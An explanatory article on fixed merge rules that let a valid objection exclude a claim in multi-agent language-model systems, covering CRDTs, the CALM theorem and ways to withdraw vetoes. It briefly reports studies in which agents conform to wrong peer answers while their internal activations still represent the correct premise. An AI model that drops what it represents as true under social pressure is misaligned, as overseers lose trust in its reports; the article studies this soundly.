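# Deterministic epistemic vetoes in multi-agent systems: can a merge rule enforce what agents are allowed to believe?

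## What is a deterministic epistemic veto?

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that work on a common task and share information. In most recent systems, each agent is a large language model with its own instructions, tools and memory. Agents often make conflicting factual claims, so a system that acts on those claims needs a way to resolve the conflicts. Designers usually have the agents vote or discuss the matter until they agree. They can also write a fixed rule that merges all the agents' reports and lets certain objections, called deterministic epistemic vetoes, exclude a claim no matter how many agents support it.

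"Deterministic epistemic veto" is not an established technical term, and no published work appears to use it. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs give the same output on every machine, regardless of the order in which they arrive. "Epistemic" means that the veto blocks a claim about what is true, whereas a political veto blocks a proposal for action.

### The working definition

Here, an agent is any program that can add statements to a shared store. A claim is a statement that an agent puts forward as true, together with its source and evidence. Real systems attach more information. For example, *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for merging the memories of separate agents, also gives each claim an identifying key, a confidence, a period of validity and a status such as "active" or "overruled".

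The shared record is the store of claims and vetoes that the agents exchange. Each agent may keep its own copy, and a merge rule is a fixed function that combines two copies into one. A veto is a recorded objection that excludes a claim regardless of its support, and the claims that no veto excludes make up the admitted set. In the simplest version a copy of the record is a pair (C, V), where C is a set of claims and V a set of valid vetoes:

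- merge of (C₁, V₁) and (C₂, V₂) = (C₁ ∪ C₂, V₁ ∪ V₂)
- admitted set of (C, V) = every claim in C that no veto in V names

Neither line counts supporters, which is the whole point. An excluded claim also stays in C, so anyone can look up what it was and which objection keeps it out of the admitted set. (Whether agents who have received the same material always end up with the same record, a property known as convergence, depends on the algebra of the merge.)

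As a working definition, a deterministic epistemic veto is a fixed merge rule under which a valid objection excludes a claim, regardless of the claim's support. Whoever writes the rule for a given system has to define "valid" in advance by specifying who may object, to which claims, and with what evidence. Without these criteria, any objection from any agent would remove a claim.

The objection must also be binding. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking the work of language-model agents, requires the controller, the program running the agent, to enforce a checker's verdict rather than treat it as advice the agent may ignore. Some mechanisms called vetoes are not binding. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied three copies of one model, cast as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, which judge whether some evidence supports a claim. Their verdicts are combined by a fixed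 list of rules, which include a "skeptic veto". But the list settles any two-agent majority first, so two agents who accept the claim always outvote the skeptic, and the veto applies only when no two agents agree.

The closest working case comes from computer networking. Gaikwad and Pandey (2026), in *The Abstention Protocol*, describe CoreSec, a system that traces faults in the data-centre networks of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its agents are monitoring programs, and each one reports a device as healthy or unhealthy, or abstains. The merged state is H (healthy), U (unhealthy) or I (indeterminate), and the merge of two states x and y follows three lines:

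- U, if x = U or y = U
- H, if x = H and y = H
- I, otherwise

One unhealthy report therefore outweighs any number of healthy ones. (According to the accompanying prose, any disagreement yields I, but that cannot be right, because the formula merges U and H into U.) If the claim is "this device is healthy", an unhealthy report vetoes it. CoreSec also tests whether reports are valid. It counts a report as unhealthy only if the signal passes a set threshold, and it ignores data older than a set window. Its rule goes further than the working definition in one respect, because U is a positive finding that the device is faulty, while a veto in the minimal sense only removes a claim without proving its opposite.

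### One dispute, three procedures

Suppose three agents manage a company's nightly backup. Agents A and B each report that the backup completed, and both rely on the same log. Agent C reports that the backup failed a checksum check. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents change. The system must decide whether to treat the backup as complete, which might lead it to delete last week's copy.

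A majority vote admits the claim, two to one. Voting makes most sense when each vote brings separate information, so that voters are unlikely to make the same errors. A and B do not meet that condition. If the log shows only that the backup job finished, and the file was corrupt by then, both agents are wrong for the same reason, and the vote has counted one piece of evidence twice. Ji's panel had a strong form of this problem because its three agents shared a model as well as the evidence. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under every wording of the agents' instructions that Ji tried. Discussion before the vote can make votes even less independent. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared several voting schemes for language-model agents, with voting starting only after the third turn of discussion.

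Negotiation, which this literature mostly calls consensus, has no predictable outcome in the backup case. C might persuade A by showing it the failed checksum, or A and B might convince C that the check ran too early. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debating agents in legal reasoning, describes consensus as agents actively negotiating towards one shared conclusion, whereas voting keeps their lines of reasoning separate until the last step. Kaesberg and colleagues set the required level of agreement at more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. Negotiation relies on the better-founded argument tending to prevail, and there are reasons to doubt that it reliably does.

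One is timing. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem whose correct answer is 13. After they exchange their reasoning, one agent switches to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A system that stopped a round earlier would have returned 17.

Speaking order also affects a debate's accuracy. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, changing only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the other two. When it spoke last, it had less influence on the final answer and the debates were less accurate. The result covers ten pairings of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, so it is probably not specific to one model.

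An operator may also learn little from the agents' final agreement about how they reached it. In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the disagreement was lost through agents reconsidering on a second pass and conforming to the answers they were shown. Full debate added only a little. If A, B and C all end up reporting that the backup completed, an operator still cannot tell whether anyone answered the point about the checksum.

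If a veto rule lists a failed checksum as a valid objection, C's report excludes the claim, whether or not C persuades anyone and however many agents have read the log. This works only if people can identify in advance which kinds of evidence should override support, and if C's report really is evidence of that kind. Those are demanding assumptions, because whoever wrote the rule had to make the judgement before the dispute arose, without having seen this backup.

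The same choice arises in belief merging, the branch of logic that combines several agents' stated beliefs into one consistent set. The encyclopedia entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes four medical experts, three of whom believe a vaccine works in people over 65 and one of whom believes it does not. If all four are equally reliable, the combined set should plausibly include the majority's view. If the lone expert is more trustworthy, it may be better to adopt that expert's view. A veto builds this second judgement into the merge rule, but gives priority to a type of evidence rather than to a person. The entry also notes that "knowledge" in this field means whatever formulas an agent accepts, true or not, and a claim admitted to a shared record may likewise be false.

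### Why use a fixed rule, and what can go wrong

The plainest reason to use a fixed merge is repeatability. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a repeated negotiation may reach a different result. A fixed merge applied to the same claims and vetoes admits the same set of claims every time. The agents' behavior can still vary, so if C skips the checksum on another run, the record will contain no veto and the claim will be admitted.

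A fixed rule is also easier to audit. CoreSec records which monitoring programs passed, failed or abstained, and which settings affected the outcome. The system it replaced added up weighted scores and identified the device with the highest total as the cause, even when the network was not at fault. Gaikwad and Pandey report that false positives fell from 18–22 percent to below 1 percent. They changed many things at once, including thresholds fitted to the network's layout, so the drop is weak evidence for the merge rule alone.

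Debate can expose errors, but it can also suppress correct minority opinions through social pressure, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a work on when to overturn a majority of debating agents. The economists Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) analyse the protection of minorities more formally in *Get Rid of Unanimity*. They study a group that must choose between a reform and the status quo, where each member can vote yes, no or veto. The reform passes only if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. They prove that, for a group that wants only reforms that leave no member worse off, this rule does at least as well as both simple majority and unanimity, and strictly better than one of them, whatever the model's parameters.

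The proof does not carry over directly to a record of facts. In the model, some members lose from any reform and always veto it, as the rule is meant to allow, whereas an agent that vetoed every claim of a certain sort would be broken. The distinction between "no" and "veto" still seems worth borrowing. Members who share the group's aim can vote no when they have doubts, and in equilibrium they veto only when the available signals differ strongly in precision. A failed checksum weighed against a line in a log seems to be such a case. A record could store a weaker objection, such as a vague suspicion about the backup, as a doubt without letting it exclude anything.

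The opposite risk is that one objector can block a true claim. Suppose C objects because it compared the new backup with the checksum of last week's file. The backup is fine and the claim is true, but the rule still excludes the claim. Even if ten more agents inspected the backup and confirmed the claim, the admitted set would not change. Kaesberg and colleagues mention a human version of the problem, in which decision by consensus concentrates power in individuals with "vetos".

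A veto rule can become impossible to satisfy while appearing to work. This happened in a recent system for automated mathematics described in *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), which required three different models to approve each attempted proof of an open problem. The software recorded a crash or an unreadable reply as a failure to approve. In 10 of 12 checks, one of the models returned an error or nothing usable, so approval was impossible regardless of the mathematics, and the output looked just like an ordinary unanimous rejection. Disagreement among the checkers did seem to help on three occasions, when one model approved an alleged solution that another rejected. A system with only the approving model would have announced that it had solved the problem, but a majority rule would also have stopped all three, since no second model approved. With twelve checks and no expert ruling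 on the contested proofs, the case does not establish that the veto blocked a true result or that it stopped a false one.

### Abstaining, and leaving a conflict open

The failure in that prover came from treating an abstention as a rejection. If C crashes before it computes the checksum, C has abstained, and the record should show that nobody checked the file. Xu and colleagues recommend storing abstention and rejection as separate values and raising an error when a panel's result contains an abstention. CoreSec discards abstentions before merging, so they count neither for nor against a device.

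Missing evidence can still justify holding a claim back. CoreSec marks some signals as essential, and if one of them is stale or absent, that part of the system makes no decision. Bouton and colleagues point out that their rule is equivalent to requiring unanimity among those who do not abstain, plus a quorum under which yes votes must outnumber abstentions. Enough abstentions will therefore block a reform, though no single abstainer can. A backup system could likewise require at least one successful check before admitting a claim. This requirement would be separate from the veto, and failing it would be recorded as a different reason for rejection.

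A system can also keep both sides of a dispute without choosing between them. When two claims in MELD contradict each other, the protocol stores a link marking the contradiction and leaves it to be resolved later. In the backup case, the record would contain "the backup completed" and "the checksum failed", joined by that link, and any agent reading it would have to decide for itself whether to delete last week's copy. This is safer if C is wrong, because C cannot remove anything, but it doesn't guarantee that the next agent will take C's objection into account.

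### Four meanings of "allowed to believe"

Excluding a claim from the admitted set is a well-defined operation on a data structure. The phrase "allowed to believe" is much less precise. It can mean at least four things, and a merge rule by itself determines only the first.

1. **The claim is in the record.** More exactly, it belongs to the admitted set. After C's veto, "the backup completed" does not, although the text of the claim may remain in storage with the veto beside it.

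2. **The claim is in the agent's view.** An agent's view is the part of the record that the system actually shows it. MELD keeps overruled claims in storage and filters them out when an agent reads the record, so there the two come apart by design. Discussion formats can restrict views as well: Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, compares formats in which all agents see every message with others in which some agents see only part of the exchange. And a filter on the shared record does not cover what an agent finds elsewhere. A and B can still open the log.

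3. **The agent asserts the claim or acts on it.** A might tell a user that the backup completed, or delete the old copy, whatever the record contains. To prevent that, a controller has to check the agent's messages and actions against the admitted set before they take effect.

4. **The agent's model represents the claim as true.** This concerns the internal activations of the language model, which can differ from its output. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had models complete statements such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and then had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer. Some models gave in. From their activations Ni and Zou could often still read the original country, which nobody in the conversation had named, though how clearly varied a good deal among the four models. They describe this as a represented premise and avoid the word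 "belief". Their experiments used peer pressure and no vetoes, but the same gap could open in the backup case, with A no longer reporting a completed backup while its model goes on representing the backup as complete.

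## What must a merge rule satisfy for agents to reach the same verdict?

A merge rule can decide whether a claim belongs to the admitted set, but agents on separate machines often have no single set to consult. Instead, each agent keeps its own copy of the shared record and exchanges updates with the others over a network. If one agent's copy excludes "the backup completed" while another's admits it, the second agent may delete last week's backup despite the veto. The rule must therefore guarantee convergence, meaning that agents that have received the same claims and vetoes hold the same record.

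### Three laws and the faults they guard against

The expression x ⊔ y denotes the result of merging two copies of the record, x and y. The merge must obey three algebraic laws, each of which protects the record from something networks routinely do.

- Commutativity, x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x, protects against reordering. Two agents may receive the same two messages in opposite orders, and they should still end up with the same record.
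- Associativity, (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z), protects against regrouping. An agent may merge a neighbour's record into its own and forward the combination, or the recipient may get the two records separately.
- Idempotence, x ⊔ x = x, protects against duplication. A sender that gets no acknowledgement will usually send again, and the second copy should change nothing.

*Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) also requires the merge to be deterministic, which probably rules out asking a language model to reconcile two records.

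A merge rule can't ensure that agents reach the same verdict if information held by one never reaches the others. Occasional lost messages do little harm when agents send their whole record from time to time, because a later copy includes everything in an earlier one, but some copy has to arrive eventually.

Many reasonable-looking merge rules break one of the laws. In the backup dispute, two agents had read the same log and a third had run a checksum. Suppose each agent stores a confidence between 0 and 1 that the backup completed, and agents merge by averaging. The checksum agent reports 0 and the two log readers report 1. If the checksum agent merges with one log reader and the other joins afterwards, the result is avg(avg(0, 1), 1) = 0.75. If the log readers merge first, the result is avg(0, avg(1, 1)) = 0.5. Neither result equals the average of all three reports, which is about 0.67.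 Averaging two numbers is commutative and idempotent but not associative, so the verdict depends on the order in which agents merge. Adding up votes is commutative and associative but not idempotent, so a resent message counts the same vote twice.

We can repair both the same way, by storing the individual reports in a set, each labelled with its agent, and computing the average or the count only when somebody reads the record. Merging then means taking the union of two sets, which obeys all three laws. A vote therefore converges just as well as a veto if the system keeps the ballots and works out the total later.

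### Join-semilattices and CRDTs

The three laws together put the records in an order, where x ≤ y means that x ⊔ y = y, so merging x into y adds nothing. The merge x ⊔ y is the least upper bound of x and y. It lies above x because x ⊔ (x ⊔ y) = (x ⊔ x) ⊔ y = x ⊔ y, and by commutativity it also lies above y. Any record z above both x and y also lies above their merge, because (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z) = x ⊔ z = z. The merge therefore keeps everything in either copy and adds nothing else. Mathematicians call an ordered set in which every two elements have a least upper bound a join-semilattice.

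Whole numbers form a join-semilattice if merging takes the larger number, and sets form one under union. The device states in CoreSec, the fault-tracing system for Azure's networks, also form one if healthy ranks lowest, indeterminate next and unhealthy highest, because CoreSec's merge then takes the higher of two states. The values "completed" and "failed" alone do not form one, because no value ranks above both. A designer has to add a value that represents the conflict, or use other information, such as a timestamp, to rank one report above the other.

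A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies converge without a coordinator. In the operation-based kind, agents send each other individual updates, and the network software generally has to deliver each update exactly once. In the state-based kind, which includes the veto below, agents send whole copies and merge them with a join. This works even if the network loses, repeats or reorders messages.

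State-based CRDTs also require that a local update f leave the record where it is or move it up the order, so that x ≤ f(x). Almeida points out that many texts mistakenly ask for monotone updates instead. Subtracting one is monotone because it keeps larger numbers larger, but it moves every number down. Under the correct requirement, no agent may delete a veto from its copy of the record. If an agent did so anyway, the next merge with a copy that still held the veto would restore it.

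### The simplest veto that converges

Merging pairs (C, V) of claims and vetoes by taking the union of each part obeys all three laws as long as both sets only grow. For simplicity, let V contain only the vetoed claims, so that the admitted set is B = C \ V; a real system would also store who objected and why. CRDT designers call this structure a two-phase set. *Keep CALM and CRDT On* (Laddad, Power and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of sets, one of items users have added and one of items they have removed, and traces it to Amazon's shopping cart.

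The proof of convergence is short. Every copy starts as (∅, ∅), and each message i carries a pair (Cᵢ, Vᵢ), usually with a single claim or a single veto in it. Suppose an agent has received messages 1 to n, in any order, some of them repeatedly and some of them inside other agents' merged copies. Each merge took a union in each part, so the agent now holds

(C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ, V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ).

Union is commutative, associative and idempotent, so this pair depends only on which messages went into it. Any other agent that has received the same n messages therefore holds the same pair. Since B depends only on the pair, both agents have the same admitted set.

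Let b be the claim "the backup completed". Agent P receives the claim first and agent Q receives the veto first:

| | P's record (C, V) | P's admitted set | Q's record (C, V) | Q's admitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (∅, ∅) | ∅ | (∅, ∅) | ∅ |
| After one message | ({b}, ∅) | {b} | (∅, {b}) | ∅ |
| After both messages | ({b}, {b}) | ∅ | ({b}, {b}) | ∅ |
| After a repeat of the claim | ({b}, {b}) | ∅ | ({b}, {b}) | ∅ |

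Simpler designs fail in the case shown in Q's column, where the veto arrives before the claim. If a veto were an instruction to delete a claim, Q would find nothing to delete and then accept the claim when it arrived. P would have deleted it, so the two would disagree permanently. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the same race in shopping carts, where "add" and "delete" can reach different servers in different orders. The usual solution is to store deletions as a second growing set, as V does here.

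The proof assumes that every agent computes B in the same way and from the record only. If each agent checked whether a veto was valid by consulting a language model, or by ignoring vetoes more than an hour old by its local clock, two agents with identical records could admit different claims. The validity test therefore has to be a fixed function of the veto's contents.

The merged pair also leaves out how the dispute unfolded. P and Q finish with the same record, although P admitted the claim for a while and Q never did. The record also does not show whether the checksum agent had seen the claim before objecting. In *Decoupling Correctness from Policy*, Ren, Zhang and Cheng (2025) criticize CRDTs in general for this, since two different histories can produce the same final value. In their design for multi-agent systems, each contribution carries its own identifier and those of the contributions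 it follows from, so the copies converge on a graph of which contributions led to which. A veto could carry the same kinds of identifiers, and the merge would still be a union. Ren and colleagues allow for agents crashing but assume they never break the protocol, an assumption the simple (C, V) proof also needs.

A more mundane drawback is that the record never shrinks. An agent can't safely drop an old claim and its veto on its own, because a delayed duplicate of the claim could then arrive with no veto to block it. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that machines must eventually agree on what to discard, though they can do this in the background. Exchanging large records also takes bandwidth. *ConflictSync* (Gomes, Rodrigues and Baquero, 2025) had two copies compare compact summaries before sending what was missing, which transferred up to 18 times less data than sending full copies.

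### Rules that converge and still lose the veto

Last-writer-wins is a common way to settle conflicts between copies. Each value carries a timestamp, and the merge keeps the value with the later one. If no two timestamps are equal, the values form a single line from earliest to latest, and taking the later of two obeys all three laws. (If two values share a timestamp and each agent keeps its own, the copies diverge.)

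So last-writer-wins converges, but a later assertion undoes the veto. Suppose the checksum agent records its objection at 02:10, and at 02:15 one of the log readers rereads the same log and again reports that the backup completed. Every copy then converges on "completed", although no agent has learned anything new.

A veto can lose to the claim it contradicts as soon as an agent files it, if its timestamp is too early. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) identifies an error of this kind in a published database algorithm, which fixed each transaction's timestamp when the transaction began. A transaction could then read a value with a later timestamp than its own and overwrite it, and the database would rank the new value as older. In the backup case, a checksum run might start at 02:00, finish at 02:10 and contradict a claim made at 02:05. If the system stamps the veto with the run's starting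 time, the claim wins. Hellerstein's fix is to assign the timestamp when the transaction ends and make it later than the timestamp of anything the transaction has read.

Sets that allow removal raise a similar problem. If one agent adds an item while another removes it, and neither has seen the other's change, the designer can let the addition win, let the removal win, or go by timestamps. Almeida finds it most appealing for a removal to cancel only the additions its author had already seen, so that nobody's work is removed by someone who didn't know about it. This rule suits a shopping list but not a veto, because a log reader who repeats the claim before hearing of the objection would keep it in the set. Even if removals win, an ordinary set lets an agent add the item again later. In a two-phase set, a removed item can never come back. A veto needs this property, though Almeida treats it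 as a limitation. It also makes a mistaken veto permanent unless the design adds a way to withdraw one.

A merge rule can also keep a conflict on record instead of picking a winner. In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for computers that take reports from several sources. A claim can have the value "neither" (no report), "true", "false" or "both". The values are ordered by how much information they carry, with "neither" at the bottom, "true" and "false" level with each other above it, and "both" at the top. Merging "true" with "false" gives "both", and no further report changes that. The values form a join-semilattice, so copies converge, and anyone who reads the result can see that the sources disagree. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (Semenov and Aksenov, 2026) draws a related contrast between last-writer-wins registers, which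 hide conflict resolution from users, and registers that keep all the concurrent values and leave the decision for later.

The pair (C, V) encodes the same four values, since a claim can be in neither set, in C only, in V only, or in both. Taking unions moves a claim upwards just as Belnap's merge does, although the match is a little loose because a veto is an objection to a claim and need not be evidence that the claim is false. Unions preserve every veto, but a veto is binding only because of the formula B = C \ V, which excludes any claim that is in both sets. A system could merge its records in the same way and instead send those claims to a human reviewer.

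### Why an admitted claim stays provisional

Convergence guarantees the same verdict only for agents that have received the same messages. It doesn't stop an agent from acting on a wrong verdict before then. In the table above, P admitted b after its first message and excluded it after its second. If P deleted last week's backup between the two, later correcting its record would not restore the file.

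Laddad and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shopper who puts a potato and a Ferrari in an online cart, removes the Ferrari and checks out. If the checkout request reaches a server before the removal does, the shopper buys the Ferrari too. They joke that CRDTs offer "Schrödinger consistency", which holds only as long as nobody reads the data.

The problem is that the admitted set B is not monotone. A function f from sets to sets is monotone if S ⊆ T implies f(S) ⊆ f(T), so adding input never removes an earlier output. The record is monotone in the set of messages, because more messages can only enlarge C and V. But when the record grows from ({b}, ∅) to ({b}, {b}), B shrinks from {b} to ∅.

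No cleverer program can remove this problem, because of the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"). Hellerstein proposed the idea in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for a formal model of networked databases. As Hellerstein and Alvaro state it, separate machines can run a program consistently without coordination exactly when the program is monotone. A program is consistent if it produces the same outputs whatever order or batches its messages arrive in. Coordination means the messages a machine would need even if it already held all the data, to check that the others had nothing to add.

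Hellerstein and Alvaro explain the difference with two tasks that both involve searching for paths in a graph spread over several machines. In a deadlock, transactions wait for one another in a circle. A machine that finds a circle can announce it at once, because no further information will make it disappear. Garbage collection deletes objects that nothing refers to. A machine that sees no reference to an object can't safely delete it, because another machine may hold one.

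"Nobody has vetoed this claim" has the same form as "nothing refers to this object". Suppose P receives some messages and, without coordinating, declares that b is permanently free of vetoes. In a second run, P receives exactly the same messages, but the checksum agent has filed a veto that is still on its way. P cannot tell the two runs apart, so it makes the same declaration, which is now false. As long as messages can take arbitrarily long and P cannot rule out an objection elsewhere, a local rule can avoid error only by never declaring a claim final. *Complete CALM* reaches the same conclusion about the two-phase set as part of a more general theorem covering any function between ordered domains. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, also prove CALM for a model of distributed computation.

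The limit applies only to accepting a claim, which an agent cannot safely do by itself. It can safely reject one, because "somebody has vetoed b" is monotone, so an agent that has seen a valid veto can treat the exclusion as final without asking anyone. Laddad and colleagues recommend queries of this form, which return "true" or "unknown" but never "false". This asymmetry suits backups, because keeping an old file for too long does little harm. It would suit a claim such as "the building is on fire" less well, because holding back is then the more harmful mistake.

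A majority vote can avoid the problem when the voters are known in advance. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein describes an election with three voters, each of whom casts at most one unchangeable ballot. Two ballots for the same candidate settle the result, whatever the third is, so the election is monotone. In the backup dispute, a majority vote could become final as soon as both log readers had reported, without waiting for the checksum agent. Under a veto rule, the claim becomes final only after all three have reported, because any single objection can outweigh all the support.

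The impossibility half of the theorem also depends on the kind of network. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that it fails when machines work in synchronous rounds and broadcast their data to one another. Every machine then knows when a round has ended, so it can learn something from not receiving a message. This exception is probably of limited use, because agents on an ordinary network would first have to build those rounds, and Hellerstein and Alvaro count the barriers between rounds as a form of coordination.

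### Waiting, sealing a round or accepting the delay

The most cautious response is to wait until every agent on a list has answered "veto" or "no objection" before anyone acts on claim b. If "no objection" binds the agent that gives it, the claim is final once the last answer arrives. But one crashed agent, or a break in the network, can delay a claim indefinitely. Coordination can also be slow. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite work in which advanced key-value stores, a simple kind of database, spent up to 90 percent of their time waiting for coordination, while one that avoided coordination ran more than a hundred times faster. Language-model agents often take seconds to produce an answer, so message delays probably matter less to them than a missing agent.

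One way to wait for fewer agents, listed by Laddad and colleagues, is to write to a majority of copies and read from a majority. With five copies, a veto counts as filed once three have stored it, and an agent that wants to act on b reads any three. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so the reader finds every veto filed before the read began, even if two copies are down. It won't find a veto filed after the read ends.

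Alternatively, the rule can let only one agent veto each kind of claim. Hellerstein points out that when only one participant may make a choice, it can do so without consulting the others. If only the checksum agent could veto claims about backups, its "no objection" would be final. However, evidence held by any other agent could no longer block such a claim.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a neater solution for shopping carts, in which the checkout message lists every earlier update and servers delay the checkout until they have processed them all. This works because the shopper knows which items she removed. An agent can't make a complete list of vetoes, because it would miss the ones it hasn't heard about, and those are the dangerous ones. A list would still help when one agent gives an order and another carries it out. If the first has seen the checksum agent's report, it can name that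 report in the order, and the second won't act on a copy of the record that lacks it.

Agents seal a round by agreeing on exactly which claims and vetoes belong to it. Once they seal round 7, for example, the set B₇ = C₇ \ V₇ never changes. Hellerstein compares this to closing the polls and classes it as a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out results later input could have produced. An agent cannot safely seal a round alone, because if P closes it while Q still accepts vetoes for it, the two may never agree on B₇. The agents therefore need either a consensus protocol or one designated agent to decide which claims and vetoes the round includes. They can then compute B₇ separately without further coordination, because they all start from the same unchanging input.

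A sealed round gives every agent the same final answer, but the answer may be wrong. If the failed checksum arrives a minute after the cut-off, round 7 still admits the claim, and the objection isn't considered until round 8. A timeout also seals a round, for example when a system waits thirty seconds for the last agent and then goes ahead without it.

Some systems can narrow the gap but not close it. Almeida describes a property called causal stability. A message is causally stable at an agent when every message that agent receives from then on comes from a sender that had already seen the first one. Once b is stable at P, P has already received every veto written without knowledge of the claim. But an agent that has seen the claim can still object to it later. Also, no new messages become stable during a network break, so a system that required stability before acting would again have to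 wait.

The remaining choice is to accept the delay and act on the local copy of B. How long a veto takes to arrive then depends on how often agents exchange records, since the algebra of the merge sets no upper limit on the delay. This is reasonable when somebody can undo the action. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that sells an item it doesn't have, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. A backup system could move last week's copy to a holding folder for a few days before deleting it, and move it back if a veto arrives.

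A system can require up-to-date information for some actions and not others. Laddad and colleagues mention Zanzibar, Google's system for checking who may access what, which lets callers choose between an up-to-date answer and a recent one that may be out of date. An agent could likewise answer a routine question about the backup from its own copy of the record, and wait for the other agents only before permanently deleting something.

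## What happens when a veto is mistaken or dishonest?

If the checksum agent uses last week's checksum and wrongly vetoes the claim that a backup is sound, the simplest veto rule excludes that claim permanently, even after the agent discovers its mistake.

A permanent veto conflicts with an ordinary standard of rational belief. Someone who drops a belief because of an objection should be ready to take it up again if the objection turns out to be baseless.

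### Losing knowledge by sharing evidence

*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) shows that agents can lose knowledge by pooling their evidence. In its model, a piece of evidence is the set of possible worlds in which that evidence is true. An agent believes a proposition if it has evidence that supports the proposition and is consistent with all its other evidence, including any it can get by combining pieces. It knows the proposition if that supporting evidence is also true.

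Their example is a murder trial. The accused, Charles, is guilty if he committed the killing or intended to, which leaves four possible worlds:

| World | Charles did the killing | Charles intended to kill | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | no | yes |
| w₂ (the actual world) | yes | yes | yes |
| w₃ | no | no | no |
| w₄ | no | yes | yes |

Alice, the jury foreperson, has heard true testimony that Charles meant to kill (w₂ or w₄) and a false alibi from his friend Ed (w₃ or w₄). Together these leave only w₄, where Charles is guilty. Nothing Alice has heard conflicts with the testimony about intent, so she knows that he is guilty. Bob, the detective, has a true eyewitness report of the killing (w₁ or w₂) and forged love letters suggesting that Charles had no such intent (w₁ or w₃). These leave only w₁, where Charles is also guilty, so Bob knows that he is guilty too. Once Alice and Bob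 share all their evidence, the alibi and the letters together leave only w₃, where Charles is innocent. All the evidence of guilt conflicts with that combination, so neither of them can still believe that he is guilty.

Group Monotonicity, the principle that a group knows whatever any part of it knows, fails here. Some logicians took this as an objection to this way of defining group knowledge, and one restored the principle by pooling only what the members know, leaving out their other evidence. Baltag and colleagues reply that real agents couldn't do this. Alice cannot tell that the testimony is true and the alibi false, so the best she can do is share both. They conclude that if knowledge is fallible, any realistic account of group knowledge has to give up the principle.

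This seems right, and it fits the veto record closely. As members share, the group's evidence only grows while its beliefs can shrink, just as C and V only grow while the admitted set can lose a claim. The example also shows why a group needs a way to discard evidence. If the police prove that Ed lied and everyone discards the alibi, no consistent combination of the remaining evidence rules out guilt, so Alice and Bob both know again that Charles is guilty. But the model's sharing operation can only add evidence, and the simplest veto has the same limitation.

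### Ways to withdraw a veto

Agents can withdraw a veto from a record that only grows if the withdrawal is recorded as an addition. A designer could add a third set, W, for withdrawals and count a veto only while it is in V and not in W. But if both sets list only claims, W has the same defect as V, because after one withdrawal nobody can ever veto that claim again. Each veto therefore needs its own label.

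The observed-remove set works this way. *A Low-Cost Set CRDT Based on Causal Lengths* (Yu and Rostad, 2020) describes how every addition gets a new label made of the agent's name and a running number, and a removal lists the labels its author has seen. Merging takes the union of the additions and the union of the removals. An item belongs to the set if at least one of its additions has no matching removal. This structure was a poor choice for claims, but it is cautious for vetoes because an objection survives any withdrawal whose author hadn't seen it.

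The labels of withdrawn vetoes stay in the record, which adds data. Yu and Rostad also tested a version that drops the labels of removed items and keeps a summary of the updates each copy has seen. That summary stays compact only if every message arrives after the messages it depends on. To their surprise, this version was slower at updating and merging than the ordinary one in every mix of additions and removals. They ran all ten copies in a single process, so the test provides little evidence about the overhead of sending the data over a network.

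Yu and Rostad's own design replaces the labels with one whole number per item, which they call its causal length. When the design is applied to vetoes, 0 means nobody has objected to the claim, an odd number means a veto stands, and a positive even number means someone has withdrawn the veto. An agent vetoes by raising an even number by one and withdraws a veto by raising an odd number by one. Merging two copies keeps the larger number, so the copies converge.

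The saving has a drawback when a veto and a withdrawal cross on the network. Suppose the checksum agent, C, has vetoed the backup claim and everyone has received the veto, labelled C1. C then discovers that it used the wrong checksum and withdraws the veto. Before the withdrawal reaches agent D, D opens the archive, finds half the files missing and issues its own veto, D1.

| | Observed-remove set (filed; withdrawn) | Causal length |
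|---|---|---|
| Both agents at the start | {C1}; ∅, veto stands | 1, veto stands |
| C after withdrawing | {C1}; {C1}, no veto | 2, no veto |
| D after vetoing | {C1, D1}; ∅, veto stands | 1, veto stands |
| Both agents after the messages arrive | {C1, D1}; {C1}, veto stands | 2, no veto |

Both designs converge, but on opposite verdicts. With causal lengths, D's veto had no effect because the number was already odd, and C's withdrawal then cancelled D's objection, which C had never seen. Yu and Rostad consider this behaviour more appropriate for general-purpose sets because it treats additions and removals symmetrically. For vetoes the symmetry looks like a mistake, because C's reason for withdrawing its own objection has no bearing on the missing files.

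A designer can fix this by keeping a separate number for each agent and claim, and letting only that agent raise it. In the example, C's number would be 2 and D's would be 1, so the claim would stay out. This fix assumes that agents keep track of their own numbers. If C crashed and restarted from an old copy with its number still at 0, it might number a new veto 1, and the other agents, which already have 2, would ignore it.

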